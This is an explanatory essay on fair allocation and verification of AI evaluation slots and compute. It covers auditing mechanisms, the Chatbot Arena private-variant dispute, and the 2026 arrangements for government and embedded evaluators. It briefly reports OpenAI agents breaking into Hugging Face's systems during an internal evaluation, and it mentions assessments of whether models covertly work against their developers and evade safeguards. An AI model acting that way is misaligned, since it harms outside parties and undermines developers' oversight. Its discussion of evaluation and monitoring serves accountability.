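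The harder a developer is to check, the more likely it is to become the favourite, and Ben-Porath and colleagues show that being the favourite is never a disadvantage. Their model treats the cost of a check as fixed, but a real developer could improve its chances of becoming the favourite by keeping poor records, which would make it harder to check. An institute could prevent this by assuming the same checking cost for every developer and billing each one for any excess. If it also had the same expectations of each developer, all of them would qualify equally as the favourite, and the institute could restore equal treatment by drawing lots among them, without leaving itself worse off.

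### More slots than checks

An institute may have several slots but too few experts to check every claim. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024) studies an operator who has m identical items to allocate and can check at most k applicants, where k is smaller than m. Checks are free up to that limit.

Suppose three developers apply for two slots and the institute can check one claim. If it gave the slots to the developers with the two highest claims, a developer with a weak case would get nothing by being honest. By claiming the top rating, it would get a slot whenever the institute checked the other winner. The institute could prevent this by checking the highest claim and raffling off the other slot, but that is more cautious than necessary because a liar would have no chance of a slot. The institute could let merit decide more often and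 still deter lying.

Erlanson and Kleiner prove that the best rule is what they call a merit-with-guarantee rule. If ratings are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, it has cutoffs of about 0.35 and 0.45 in this example:

- A developer that claims more than 0.45 earns a slot if its claim is one of the two highest.
- A developer that claims between 0.35 and 0.45 earns a slot only if its claim is the highest.
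- Any remaining slots go by lottery to developers that have not earned one.

The institute checks one of the developers that earned a slot, and a developer caught lying gets nothing. If three developers have ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the first two earn slots. If the ratings are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, only the first developer earns one, and the other two enter a lottery for the second slot.

The lottery makes honesty worthwhile for weak applicants. On average, it gives a developer with a low rating a 35 percent chance of a slot. If the same developer claimed the top rating, it would always appear to earn a slot, but the institute would check it 65 percent of the time, so its chance of keeping the slot would also be 35 percent. In general, the probability of a check must be at least as large as the increase in the developer's chance of a slot, above this guaranteed minimum, that the claim would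 bring. When the institute cannot check every winner, it has to allocate some slots by lottery.

In this example, one check achieves almost nine tenths of the possible improvement over a pure lottery. The two chosen models have an average total rating of 1.22, compared with 1 for the lottery and 1.25 if the institute knew everything.

Unlike the rule with a favourite, however, this rule rewards honesty only if developers don't know one another's claims. If the developer with a rating of 0.2 learns that its rivals have 0.9 and 0.6, it knows that it will get nothing by being honest, so it might as well claim 1 and hope to escape the check. AI developers often talk about their coming models in public, so an institute could not rely on them not knowing their rivals' claims.

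### When the operator learns the truth too late

Both rules let the institute check a claim before it hands over the slot. Often it learns the truth later, for instance when testers discover that a supposedly finished model keeps changing. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2016), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-Post Verification and Limited Penalties*, consider an operator that always learns the winner's true figure afterwards but can destroy only part of what the winner gained.

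If this operator simply chooses the highest claim, every developer will end up claiming the maximum. A developer with a low rating would almost never win honestly, so it claims the maximum and accepts the penalty if it wins. Developers with middling ratings then have to do the same to have a chance, and so do those with high ratings. The claims no longer help the operator distinguish between developers, so its choice is effectively random.

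To keep developers honest, the operator has to give the weak ones a reasonable chance of winning. If the penalty destroys 40 percent of the winner's benefit, a liar keeps 60 percent, so every honest developer needs at least 60 percent of the chance that the highest claim would bring. With few applicants, the best rule limits claims to a fixed range and chooses the highest. With many, the operator makes a shortlist and draws the winner from it. Every developer that claims to be above a cutoff goes on the list, and each of the others is added with a set probability, slightly under 60 percent in this example.

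An institute that can do little more than cut a test short is in a weak position by this standard. If ending the test early removes only a tenth of the developer's benefit, weak applicants must have at least 90 percent of the strongest applicant's chance of being selected, which is almost an even lottery.

### Exclusion as the penalty

An operator that repeatedly allocates the same resource can also punish a developer that lies by excluding it from later rounds. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) shows how effective this threat can be when the operator takes no payments and knows nothing in advance about what developers want.

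In their simplest rule, the highest claim wins each round. The operator then audits the winner with probability p and permanently excludes it if the claim was false. One win is worth at most 1, so a developer has no reason to lie as long as p times its expected future winnings is at least 1. With K developers and T rounds, the operator carries out pT audits on average, and the total value lost compared with a perfect allocation is at most

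K(K − 1) / p.

With five developers, 1,000 rounds and an audit rate of 10 percent, that means 100 audits and a loss of up to 200.

Dai and colleagues improve on this by adjusting the audit rate to what each developer has to lose. A developer that can expect many more wins needs few audits, and the rate rises as the last round approaches and exclusion becomes less of a threat. The loss is then at most K², or 25 for five developers, however many rounds there are, and the number of audits grows only with the logarithm of T. The operator has to estimate how often each developer would win, and it lets all the developers object. A winner will object if the estimate is too low, because that would bring it more audits, and its rivals will object if it is too high.

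For evaluation slots, these bounds are less useful than they look. The audit rate is

4(1 + K²) / (rounds left × the developer's chance of winning × the minimum value of a win),

or 100 percent if the formula gives more than 1. With five developers that each win a fifth of the time and a minimum value of 0.5, the rate is 1,040 divided by the number of rounds left. The operator would therefore have to audit every winner in the last 1,040 rounds. The method may suit a computing cluster that schedules millions of jobs, but an institute that runs a few dozen tests would save nothing.

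A more basic problem is that Dai and colleagues assume an audit reveals how much the winner truly valued the resource, although they extend the result to audits that contain errors or that developers can distort. An outsider can measure how many hours a job ran, but not what the job was worth to its owner. The rule would work better if developers competed on something measurable, such as how much of their reserved time they will use. If the resource is safety testing, permanently excluding a developer would also harm the public.

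### How often to check and how much to fine

Where the operator can impose fines, a short calculation shows how often it needs to catch liars. Let G be what a developer gains from a lie and p the probability that the operator catches it. If caught, the developer loses the gain and pays a fine F on top. A liar can then expect

(1 − p)G − pF,

and lying doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which means that

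p ≥ G / (G + F).

If the gain is 2 and the fine is 6, the operator must catch at least 25 percent of lies. If it misses a fifth of the lies it audits, it must audit about 31 percent of claims. If it can't take back the gain because the developer has already used the slot, the condition becomes p ≥ G/F, and the operator must catch at least a third of lies.

Legal caps on fines can make the detection rate needed to deter false claims unrealistically high. Suppose that a false claim gets a developer compute worth $500 million and the largest permitted fine is $10 million. Even if the operator can recover the full $500 million, it has to catch about 98 percent of false claims to make lying unprofitable on average.

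A large fine also has a cost if audits sometimes accuse honest developers. Let q be the probability that an honest developer has to pay the fine by mistake. Honesty then brings an expected loss of qF, and the smallest fine that deters lying is

F = (1 − p)G / (p − q).

With p at 25 percent, G at 2 and no mistakes, this gives 6 again. If q is 5 percent, the fine has to be at least 7.5. But an honest developer that is free to stay out will join only if taking part is worth more to it than qF. If taking part is worth 1, the fine can't be higher than 20, so any fine between 7.5 and 20 works. If q is 12.5 percent, the fine must be at least 12 to deter lying and at most 8 to keep honest developers in, so no fine works. A heavier fine deters lying but gives honest developers more reason to stay out, while a more accurate audit helps with both problems.

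*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a market in which strangers rent out their computers to run AI models. An owner might cheat by running a smaller model than the customer paid for. Lin and Zhang propose holding back each payment for, say, seven days, so that an owner caught cheating loses all the payments still held. An owner who serves 2,000 jobs a day would have 14,000 payments at risk. If an audit detects 90 percent of cheating, auditing one job in 12,600 is enough to deter it. Even if that rate were doubled as a safety margin, each owner would need only about one audit every three days.

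The limit is again the accuracy of the audits. If honest owners will accept losing 1 percent of their income to false accusations, an audit can wrongly accuse at most 0.9 percent of the honest jobs it examines. Holding back more money doesn't relax this limit, because it allows fewer audits but makes each mistake cost an honest owner proportionally more. Lin and Zhang are describing their own system, and these detection rates are assumed, not measured.

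### Charging for reserved compute that goes unused

Developers often have to reserve compute before they know whether they will need it, which gives them a reason to reserve too much. In *Allocation for Social Good*, Lundy, Wei and colleagues propose a remedy designed for food banks, which divide shipments among local pantries and can often see what happens to the food. In the basic version, each pantry wants one shipment and knows only how likely it is to need it. Lundy and colleagues show that a food bank can leave pantries as well off as possible by charging only for unused food.

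The same rule could apply to a block of compute that is worth 1 to a developer that turns out to need it and nothing otherwise. Suppose developer A has an 80 percent chance of needing it and developer B has a 60 percent chance. In an ordinary second-price auction, A would win and pay 0.6. Under this rule A still wins, but it pays nothing if it uses the block and 0.6/(1 − 0.6), or 1.5, if it doesn't. On average, A pays 0.2 × 1.5, or 0.3.

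To win, B would have to claim a probability above 80 percent. It would then owe 0.8/(1 − 0.8), or 4, whenever it left the block idle. B would leave it idle 40 percent of the time, so it would pay 1.6 on average for a block worth 0.6 to it.

An operator that takes no money can record the charges as a debt, which a participant clears by sitting out rounds. In an example from Lundy and colleagues, a participant is charged 5, 0 and 3 over three rounds. Each missed round cancels 4 of the debt, so the participant misses two. The operator sets the amount cancelled to the average net benefit of a round, so that missing a round is as bad for the participant as making the payment it replaces. *Allocation for social good* (Lundy, 2019) extends the approach to participants that want several units, using the VCG allocation with modified payments.

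All of this depends on the operator being able to tell whether a developer really used what it received. Unused compute is harder to spot than food spoiling in a warehouse, because a developer can keep idle chips busy with pointless calculations, as users of the search company's cluster did when they ran empty loops. Suppose this costs B 0.05 in electricity. B can then claim to be 90 percent sure of needing the block, win it, and fake its use whenever it has no real work. It gains 0.58 on average, whereas an unavoidable charge would have cost it 1. If every developer does this, they will all claim to be certain, and the operator will learn nothing from the claims.

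In effect, the charge for idle compute can't exceed the cost of faking its use. The operator could let developers return blocks early for a smaller fee, but faking use would be cheaper than returning a block if the fee were above 0.05, and a lower fee would hardly discourage anyone from reserving too much. Inspecting the jobs would expose empty loops but not a real training run that nobody needs. A developer that wants to keep compute from a rival has a further reason to fake use, because returning the block would release it to the rival.

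Developers would find it harder to waste evaluation slots unnoticed than compute, because testers see the models they submit. A developer could still submit a slightly altered old model to keep its place, so an evaluator would need to define in advance what counts as a new model.

### What outsiders can measure about compute

A cloud company can measure how long its customers use its chips, but a developer that owns its data centres measures its own use. Neither measurement shows what the chips were used for. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines what governments could verify about one another's AI activities, assuming that each side would cheat if it could and wants to protect its secrets. Competing companies would face much the same problem.

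Harack and colleagues conclude that governments cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what a data centre computes, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Agreements to pool resources for a common purpose are verifiable today, because a joint institution normally gives its members enough information to see how it uses those resources. The table lists the main methods for measuring compute.

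| Method | What it could show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and data on power supply | The approximate size of a data centre | Available now |
| Inspection of hardware | Which chips are at a declared site and how they are connected | Inspectors still need better methods, especially for continuous monitoring |
| Confidential computing, a security feature of the chip | That the chip ran particular code on particular data | Some leading chips have it, but its resistance to expert attackers is uncertain |
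| Recording devices in the network | What data went into and out of the chips | Proposed, perhaps a matter of months to build |
| Repeating a random sample of jobs | Whether a computer did the work it was paid for | Lin and Zhang run an early version |

Designing new verification features into the chips would take longer, because chipmakers would need several years to produce enough of the new chips. Outsiders would also find it very hard to confirm that a feature had no hidden purpose, because examining the whole structure of an advanced chip destroys the chip. Recording devices can use older, simpler chips, which rivals could manufacture together or test themselves.

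Harack and colleagues describe how several of these methods could work together. While a data centre runs, its chips or network devices produce commitments to all the code and data that pass through. Later, the developer takes the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected. Software there confirms that the data match the commitments, tests whether the work followed the rules, and releases only the result, so the inspectors never see the developer's model. Each part exists or relies on familiar technology, but nobody has yet shown that the whole arrangement works at scale.

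Repeating a sample of jobs requires less new equipment. In Lin and Zhang's design, each computer's owner signs a receipt for the finished work before a public random number determines which jobs to audit. Owners therefore can't limit their good behaviour to jobs they expect to be audited, and because anyone can recompute the selection, the operator can't secretly exempt favoured owners. An auditor then repeats each selected job and compares the results. Different hardware can give slightly different answers even when the owners are honest, so a strict comparison leads to false accusations, while a lenient one misses some cheating.

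### A shared limit on compute

If rival developers agreed to slow down by limiting the compute they use for training, someone would have to decide how to divide the permitted total, and each possible formula could be manipulated in a different way. Equal shares would reward a developer for splitting into several companies. Shares in proportion to existing chips would favour the largest developers and reward anyone who bought extra chips before the count. If developers could buy permits, one of them might buy more than it needed to hold back a rival. As with a clearing house, a public body should choose the formula, and it should do so before it collects the figures that go into it.

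Developers would accept a limit only if they could see that their rivals were keeping to it, and counting chips would not be enough to show this. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ training operations per quarter and a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. At full speed, the developer would reach the limit in less than 12 days. It could legitimately use the same chips to serve customers for the rest of the quarter, but this might look the same from outside as more training. A limit on the number of chips would be much easier to check, but it would also restrict how many customers a developer could serve.

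Rivals would therefore need evidence of how many chips each developer owns or rents, how much of the chips' time goes into training, and whether the developer has any undeclared sites. They would not need to see one another's models or data. Harack and colleagues point out that an agreement can also delay verification to protect secrets, so a developer might release its records only once the models concerned were on the market.

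Random sampling could reduce the cost of checking declared sites. Suppose a developer hides forbidden training in 5 percent of the hours it declares as customer service. If auditors examine six of the declared hours at random and always recognise training, they have a 26 percent chance of catching the developer, just above the 25 percent in the earlier example. With 45 hours, the chance rises to 90 percent. But sampling declared sites cannot reveal training at undeclared ones. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, which would make undeclared sites harder to find.

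Penalising developers effectively would be even harder. They can't easily unlearn what they discovered in a forbidden training run, so the operator could not fully take back the gain. Deterrence then requires the probability of detection, p, to be at least G/F, where G is the gain and F is the fine. If the fine is smaller than the gain, even certain detection isn't enough. Suppose a lead over its rivals is worth $10 billion to a developer and the largest fine is $1 billion. The developer would train the model and pay the fine. The public body could ban it from releasing the model, which would remove much of the commercial gain, but the developer could still use the model internally to help build the next one. To prevent that, auditors would have to keep checking what the developer's chips were running long after the forbidden training had ended.

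## The dispute over private testing on Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited a rule for access to AI testing on the voting site Chatbot Arena without seeing the operator's full records. A visitor to the site types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can vote for either answer, declare a tie or reject both, and learns the models' names only after voting (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The platform chooses which models appear.

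Chatbot Arena turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also rates athletes and players of online games. If models A and B have scores a and b, the probability that A wins a vote between them is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of the time, and one with a 20-point lead wins about 53 percent. The platform uses the scores that best fit all the votes, so beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one.

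Votes are scarce because each one compares only two models. A model that receives more votes gets a more precise score, and its developer sees more of the prompts that users type, which can guide further training. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. A private test is also valuable because it lets a developer see how a model would score before deciding whether to release it.

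### What the audit found

LMSYS, the research organisation then behind Chatbot Arena, allowed private tests in its May 2024 policy. Developers could enter unreleased models under anonymous labels, see the results privately and withdraw a model during the test (LMSYS, 2024). The leaderboard listed only publicly available models. The policy did not specify how many versions of a model a developer could test.

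Singh and colleagues assembled data on about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the data came from the platform's own releases, which left out private tests. To find those, the researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons from the website between January and March 2025. They asked each unnamed model who had made it, and attributed it to a developer if it consistently gave that developer's name. Models can be wrong about their origins, so the resulting counts are estimates. The researchers published the models' code names so that developers could correct any errors.

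*The Leaderboard Illusion* attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all tested before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. The startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The paper's conference version adds that the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

That model differed from the one Meta released to the public. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the leaderboard. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

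The audit also found large differences in how often models appeared. Google's models received an estimated 19.2 percent of all the data and OpenAI's 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7 percent. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34 percent of a day's comparisons, but no Reka model exceeded 3.3 percent. Of the 243 models, 205 had almost stopped appearing, although the platform's code listed only 47 as retired.

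To estimate how much the extra data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, changing only the share of training data that came from Chatbot Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the platform. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5 percent of the comparisons. The copy with 30 percent Arena data won 42.7 percent, and the copy with 70 percent won 49.9 percent. The paper's claim of a 112 percent gain refers to the relative increase from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

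The gain from training on Arena prompts is real but narrow. Another AI model judged the answers, and scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. ArenaHard rankings closely match Chatbot Arena rankings for models in general, but may not for a model trained on Arena prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many points Google or OpenAI gained from their data, or whether they trained on it at all.

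### How much the best of several tests gains

Testing many variants can raise a developer's score even if all the variants are equally good. Each score contains some error because it comes from a limited number of votes, and a developer that picks the highest score tends to pick a lucky one. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ points. The best of N equal variants then looks better than it is by

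σ · m(N) points on average,

where m(N) is the average of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. With σ = 10, the results are:

| Variants tested | m(N) | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

An error of 10 points is realistic for a new model. Between evenly matched models, a one-point difference in score changes the chance of winning by about 0.14 percentage points. After n votes without ties, the observed win rate has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points, or about 347/√n points of score. That is 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

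Singh and colleagues checked for such errors by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the platform. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The platform, by then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped. LMArena is right that the gap is unremarkable. If the margins are the usual 95 percent intervals, identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a developer that can publish the higher score and hide the lower one benefits from this kind of chance difference.

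LMArena estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 14, so the two sides have little reason to disagree about how much luck contributes. The audit's simulation produced much larger numbers, but they are unreliable. The paper's summary reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while its main text reports about 50 from 20. LMArena also points out that these results depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose.

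When variants differ in true score, most of the winner's lead can be real. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement errors have one of 10, the best-scoring of 10 variants looks about 34 points better than the average variant. About 28 of those points are real and 7 are luck (the figures are rounded). LMArena argues that helping developers find their best models is good, and for users it often is. But a rival that enters a single model has to choose it without this help. The real gain also reflects the preferences of Arena voters, who in Meta's case apparently liked long answers and emoji.

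The part of a score that is due to luck shrinks as new votes come in. If a score combines n₀ votes from the private test with n₁ later ones, roughly n₀/(n₀ + n₁) of the overstatement remains. LMArena used to publish a score once a model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing. A model's first public score could therefore come entirely from the votes that had led its developer to choose it. With 27 equally strong variants, the overstatement would start at about 16 points, fall to 8 after another 2,000 votes and drop below 2 after 18,000. But developers probably get most of the publicity from a high score in the first few days.

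### Was the rule announced, even and fair?

Singh and colleagues accused the platform of having an "unstated policy" of private testing for selected developers. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024 and had always listed only public models. The May 2024 text of the policy supports LMArena on both private testing and unpublished results, but it does not disclose that a developer could test dozens of variants at once and publish the best. LMArena effectively conceded this gap by promising to state in future that all developers may test several variants.

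Published data can also settle the dispute over open models. LMArena objected that the audit put open models' share of the data at 8.8 percent, and said the true figure was 40.9 percent. The 8.8 percent figure covers only fully open-source models. The paper now gives 8.9 percent for those and 29.7 percent for open-weight models, or 38.6 percent together, which is close to LMArena's figure. LMArena does not deny that it shows some models much more often than others. It says it favours the best models, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

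Whether LMArena applied its testing rule evenly is harder to establish. LMArena says that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked while capacity lasted, and that larger developers submit more because they build more models. It also says that in early 2025 it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, the company that led the audit, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This is good evidence that private testing was not reserved for a select group. But Cohere had never tested a model privately before then, and its researchers say they did not know that others were testing several variants until they questioned the platform in November 2024. Smaller developers may have been allowed to do the same without knowing it.

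The scraped data show which private tests took place, but not who requested them, who had to wait or whom LMArena turned away. To find out, an auditor would need LMArena's log of requests, or developers would have to pool their correspondence with it. Without either, Meta's 27 tests and Reka's one could mean that LMArena favoured Meta, or that it granted every request and Meta made more of them.

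An uneven result under an open rule can be fair if the platform should treat models equally rather than developers, but only when those models compete for separate places on the leaderboard. Most of Meta's 27 variants never appeared there. They were closer to repeated attempts at the same exam, and a developer with one model has only one attempt. Readers of the leaderboard also could not tell whether a score was a developer's only result or its best of 27. On this point the critics have the stronger case, even if LMArena never refused anyone.

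Singh and colleagues proposed publishing the score of every variant and limiting each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. With an error of 10 points, that limit would reduce the largest possible gain from luck in one round from 20 points to about 8. A developer could still run several rounds or enter more variants through an affiliate. Calculating the public score only from votes cast after the developer had chosen its model would remove the gain from luck, however many variants it tested, but not the advantage of having more variants to choose from.

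### What the platform has changed

The platform, now called Arena, still allows the private testing that caused the dispute. Its latest policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets developers test several variants, subject to capacity, and receive the results privately. The policy sets no numerical limit on variants and does not require developers to disclose how many they tried.

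Arena has done more about the scores themselves. LMArena first promised to mark a new score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since September 2025 it has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if it first tested the model anonymously, and the label stays until enough new votes arrive. In the policy, Arena does not define "enough" or say that it discards the earlier votes. It could discard them, since in July 2026 it recalculated one model's scores on several leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards.

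To prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires developers seeking a score before a model's full release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can retest it.

The rules on how often models appear have also changed. In September 2025, the policy from LMArena (2025) gave public models more comparisons if they had high or uncertain scores. By April 2026, the chance of appearing was "typically uniform", with adjustments in cases such as new or leading models. The latest version keeps the uniform rule but no longer names those examples. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, as the audit had recommended. To collect more votes, it turns a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and it has counted those votes since May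 2026.

In mid-2025, LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* that, starting in July, it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that others could reproduce it. The September version dropped this promise. It and later versions mention only "a fraction" of the data, though they still say that anyone can audit the leaderboard. An outsider with a fraction of the votes can check whether the scores are plausible but cannot recompute them exactly.

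Even a complete set of leaderboard votes would not show how many variants a developer had tried. Arena could solve this without exposing unreleased models by publishing a sealed commitment to the developer's name each time a private test begins. When the developer released a model, Arena would open all of that developer's commitments, and anyone could count the private tests.

Arena's finances have changed more than its rules. In 2024, LMSYS said that the platform was funded only by gifts of money and computing credits. The platform has since become a company and raised $100 million in May 2025 from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*. LMArena (2026) announced another $150 million in January 2026. The company began selling evaluations to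 AI developers and other businesses in September 2025, and names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations it works with. By June 2026, these sales were bringing in $100 million a year, according to Constantin's (2026) *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*.

Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Arena's income rises with the number of comparisons, votes and prompts its customers use. Arena therefore earns more when developers test more, and it publicly ranks some of the companies that pay it. This does not show that a customer can buy a better rank. But Arena's policy makes private testing subject to capacity and has no stated rule for who goes first when capacity runs short, so outsiders cannot tell whether paying customers get priority.

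## Who evaluates which developer, and in what order

Arena publishes a policy on private testing, although the policy does not explain the queue. By contrast, the government institutes and nonprofit groups that test models for dangerous behaviour mostly work under private agreements. Outsiders usually learn who tested which model from company announcements and press reports. These arrangements changed several times in 2026.

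### Government testers

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's agreements with developers are voluntary. The total number of evaluations it reports doesn't show how many each of the five developers received or which of them had to wait.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, created a separate process for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes this process. National security agencies build a classified benchmark, and any model that reaches its threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to such a model before they release it to their first "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency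 (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order contains no public criteria for choosing the trusted partners.

This lets the NSA treat developers unequally without their being able to tell, as an auctioneer can with sealed bids. Suppose developers A and B submit equally capable models, and the agency designates only A's. A has to wait 30 days before release, while B can release at once. A will assume that its model crossed the threshold and B will assume that its own did not, and they can't compare scores because the scores are classified.

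The Federation wants the Department of Defense to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. But they would be checking the decisions of the NSA, which is part of the department that would appoint them, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers. The NSA could also publish a sealed commitment to its threshold before each round of testing. A cleared inspector could later confirm that the agency had applied the same threshold to every developer, without revealing it.

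In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which retells the Politico report, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and quotes an unnamed official who called it "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

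The known cases did not reveal the rule. Anthropic had not given the British institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to some US organisations, but the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. These facts fit a policy of testing in the United States first, if American testers had finished with Astra in time, but they fit equally well with each company deciding for itself.

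The administration had withdrawn the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented.

Even a short-lived rule of this kind can determine who tests a model. Suppose the American review takes 30 days and the British one takes 20. If both start together, the developer can release its model on day 30. If the British review can't start until the American one ends, completing both delays the release to day 50. Because the British test is voluntary, a developer racing its competitors will be tempted to skip it and release on day 30.

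### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious damage while only its developer is using it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. Apollo, itself an evaluator, adds that many risks depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which evaluators can't learn by testing the model alone.

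The nonprofit evaluator METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as a partner. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that no standards yet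 existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Amodei had also said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication, according to two people cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened.

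A week later, six METR employees had desks and company hardware at Anthropic, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Another Reuters report, NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, sets out the terms. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

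Anthropic plans to give other evaluators less access than METR. Those on the lowest of its three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio started on this tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR has similar publication rights.

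OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each assessor will do. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and assess its monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

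The terms are narrower than Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve the members of an assessor's team and choose which employees they speak to. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would cover less than METR had proposed. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

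Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

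It is uncertain whether employees will talk freely. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed (CNBC, 2026).

METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but the two developers have not received equal treatment because each set its own conditions. At Anthropic, METR's access resembles that of an internal risk team, while its alignment assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. If METR reports fewer problems at OpenAI, that may be because it had less access.

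### How choice and payment can distort a report

A developer that chooses its evaluators can shop for a favourable report even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose four evaluators each have an independent 70 percent chance of finding a certain flaw. A single evaluator misses it 30 percent of the time. If the developer hires all four and publishes only the most favourable report, the published report omits the flaw 76 percent of the time. This is the same selection effect as with the private variants on Chatbot Arena. A developer can do this if it has the right to approve publication, although there is no public evidence that an AI developer has used the right in this way.

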